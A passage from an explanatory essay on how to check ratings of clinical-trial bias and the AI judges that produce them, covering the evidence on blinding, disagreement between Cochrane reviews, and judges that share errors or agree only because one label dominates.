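None of the comparisons shows an average effect. Most are too imprecise to rule one out, and the interval for outcome assessors just includes the earlier estimate of 0.87. The interval for the last comparison excludes 0.87 but overlaps with BRANDO's interval. Exaggeration was no greater for outcomes that depended more on the assessor's judgment. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, with wide intervals.

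Comparisons within a single trial, by contrast, suggest that lack of blinding exaggerates effects. Moustgaard and colleagues cite reviews of trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors rated the outcomes. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratios for subjective outcomes by 36% on average. In another 12 trials, investigators randomized patients to a blinded or an unblinded part of the study. Lack of blinding exaggerated patient-reported effects by 0.56 standard deviations in trials of complementary medicine. Because everything else about the trial is the same, these comparisons are better evidence that blinding caused the difference. But such trials are rare, and investigators may run them where they expect blinding to matter.

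Both findings could be true if lack of blinding causes serious distortion in some settings and little in most. Moustgaard and colleagues also suggest imprecision, misclassified trials and confounding as explanations. For example, trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. They recommend that reviewers keep assessing blinding as RoB 2 does until someone has replicated the study.

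The wider literature is just as mixed. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the evidence on blinding as inconsistent. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* reviewed 80 studies of this kind and counted how many found significantly larger effects in trials with high or unclear risk of bias. For yes-or-no outcomes, 11 of 18 studies did so for allocation concealment, 5 of 15 for double blinding and 3 of 14 for random sequence generation. These counts understate small effects, because a study that includes too few trials can miss a real 10% exaggeration.

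Two raters can therefore agree perfectly that a trial was unblinded without knowing how far its result is from the truth. RoB 2 sensibly responds to this evidence by having reviewers judge whether knowledge of the treatment was likely to influence the outcome. However, these studies tested simpler classifications, so they don't show whether reviewers can make that judgment correctly.

### Two reviews of the same trial

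The published ratings used as the reference standard for language models differ considerably between reviews that include the same trial. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials*, found 78 trials that appeared in more than one Cochrane review on hypertension. All the reviews used RoB 1.

| Domain | Trials on which the reviews agreed |
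|---|---|
| Random sequence | 24% |
| Concealment | 24% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 47% |
| Missing data | 75% |
| Selective reporting | 79% |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 95% |

A model that exactly copied one review's concealment ratings would usually have matched another review on only about a quarter of these trials. The disagreements were not extreme, because every one involved an "unclear" rating rather than only "low" and "high". If "unclear" and "high" count as one rating, as in the study by Savović and colleagues, agreement on concealment rises to 65%.

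This is a small sample from one field. Yao and colleagues cite a comparison by Bertizzolo (2019) of 1,604 trials across Cochrane reviews, in which agreement ranged from 57% for missing data to 81% for random sequence generation. The two studies rank the domains differently, so a model's apparent strengths may depend on whose ratings the researchers used.

The hypertension reviews also show how agreement is inflated when one rating is common. When Yao and colleagues derived an overall rating for each trial, the reviews agreed on 44 of the 78 trials, but every review had rated 40 of those "high". The reviews agreed on only four of the 38 trials that at least one review rated "low" or "unclear".

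Differences between review teams seem to explain more of the inconsistency in ratings than carelessness within teams does. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* found that only 34 of 729 reviews had given different ratings for missing data while recording the same explanation. A model trained or prompted to match one team will therefore reproduce that team's conventions, whether or not those conventions identify biased trials.

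### When judges share mistakes

A developer who distrusts the human ratings may use several AI judges and accept the verdicts they agree on. Their agreement is stronger evidence that a verdict is right when the judges tend to make different mistakes.

| Overlap between the judges' errors | How often the judges agree | How often an agreed verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 68% | 94% |
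| Half of each judge's errors come from questions that mislead both | 82% | 86% |
| All errors in common | 100% | 80% |

As judges' errors overlap more, the judges agree more often, but an agreed verdict becomes less trustworthy. Adding more judges doesn't help with questions that they all get wrong. Judges may well share errors, since developers train them on much of the same text and often give them the same prompt. In the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, for example, o3, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 all raised concerns about most trials. These three models would have agreed in raising concerns about many trials that reviewers had passed.

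Raw agreement can also be high because nearly every case gets the same label. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges give yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria for 356 answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Of these answers, 300 responded to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire, and the other 56 to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects.

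The table shows the results in English. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, but works with any number of raters.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Helpful | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Safe | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Gives warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
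| Explains its decision | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

Agreement on helpfulness was 90% in both groups, but alpha was much lower for advice because one label dominated, as in the lopsided sample used earlier to explain kappa. The figures in the table imply that about 93% of the helpfulness verdicts on advice had the same label, compared with about two thirds of those on violence and crime.

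One judge, GPT-4o mini, behaved exactly like the rule that always answers "some concerns". It gave the same safety verdict to all 300 of its own answers about advice and decisions, in English and in five translations, so its consistency across languages was 100% and alpha was impossible to calculate.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Removing it from the panel would probably raise agreement on safety, but it wouldn't show that the advice was safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no labels known to be correct, so we can't tell from their study whether Haiku or the majority was right.

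They also read some of the verdicts that one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave in English and Hindi. It was better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing omissions. Some answers predicted a credit score of 700 to 750 without a disclaimer, and the judge often failed to flag this, even though the rubric included a question about warnings. In another case, it rated an answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because of the same omission.

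The rubric has no criterion for whether the advice is correct. Six judges could agree on every item even if the predicted credit score was off by 200 points. Better agreement on these criteria would not reveal the error, because none of the judges had to check for it.

### Other ways to check a judge

Planting faults, as *Time to REFLECT* does, removes the need for human quality ratings because the experimenter knows which version is worse. This kind of test can show that a judge misses a particular kind of fault, but not how often that fault occurs in real work or whether the judge would notice faults that nobody thought to plant. A judge could also score well by objecting to everything, unless the test includes sound work and counts false alarms.

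Another option is to write whole answers with specified points included or left out, as Zhu did for the science test. A similar-looking sentence often replaced a missing point. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present. Agreement between judges couldn't have revealed this leniency if they all shared it.

Known answers also show where the judge makes errors. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five. The errors also affected pass-or-fail decisions. The judge was right on about 95% of items, but with a pass mark of six points out of ten, it made the correct decision on only 90% of the answers.

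However, the error rate depends on how hard the experimenter makes the test. Judges from the same model family made almost no errors on an earlier version, so Zhu made the test harder. The 10.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often the judge would accept missing points in students' own answers. The test also can't show that the ten points are the right ones to require. A researcher could write fictional trial reports in which the facts about envelopes and dropouts are known, but answering RoB 2's questions about what was likely would still require judgment.

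Comparing verdicts with later outcomes comes closest to testing what people want from them. Kahneman could compare his interviewers' scores with the recruits' later performance. For a risk-of-bias rating, the equivalent might be whether a large, well-run trial later confirms the result. A single case proves little, because chance can make a careless trial right or a careful one wrong. But over many cases, the results of trials that a good judge rates "low" should be confirmed more often. This check takes years, and researchers tend to repeat only some trials, which may not be typical.

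Researchers could run a quicker test by comparing effect sizes, as Savović and colleagues did. A model could rate thousands of trials in existing meta-analyses, and researchers could check whether the trials it rates poorly report larger effects than the others. They could then check whether the model's ratings predict exaggerated effects better than the published ratings do. A test this large would cost much less with a model than with human raters.

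The test would have to be large. The estimate for concealment came from 2,121 trials. With only 100, the interval around a ratio of 0.92 would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.2. The test would also be open to the confounding that makes the studies of blinding hard to interpret. A model that has read a trial's results might also mark the trial down because the effect looks too good. Its ratings would then predict large effects even though it had not detected any flaw. Researchers could reduce this risk by removing the treatment effects from the reports before the model reads them, while leaving in the numbers of patients who joined and dropped out.
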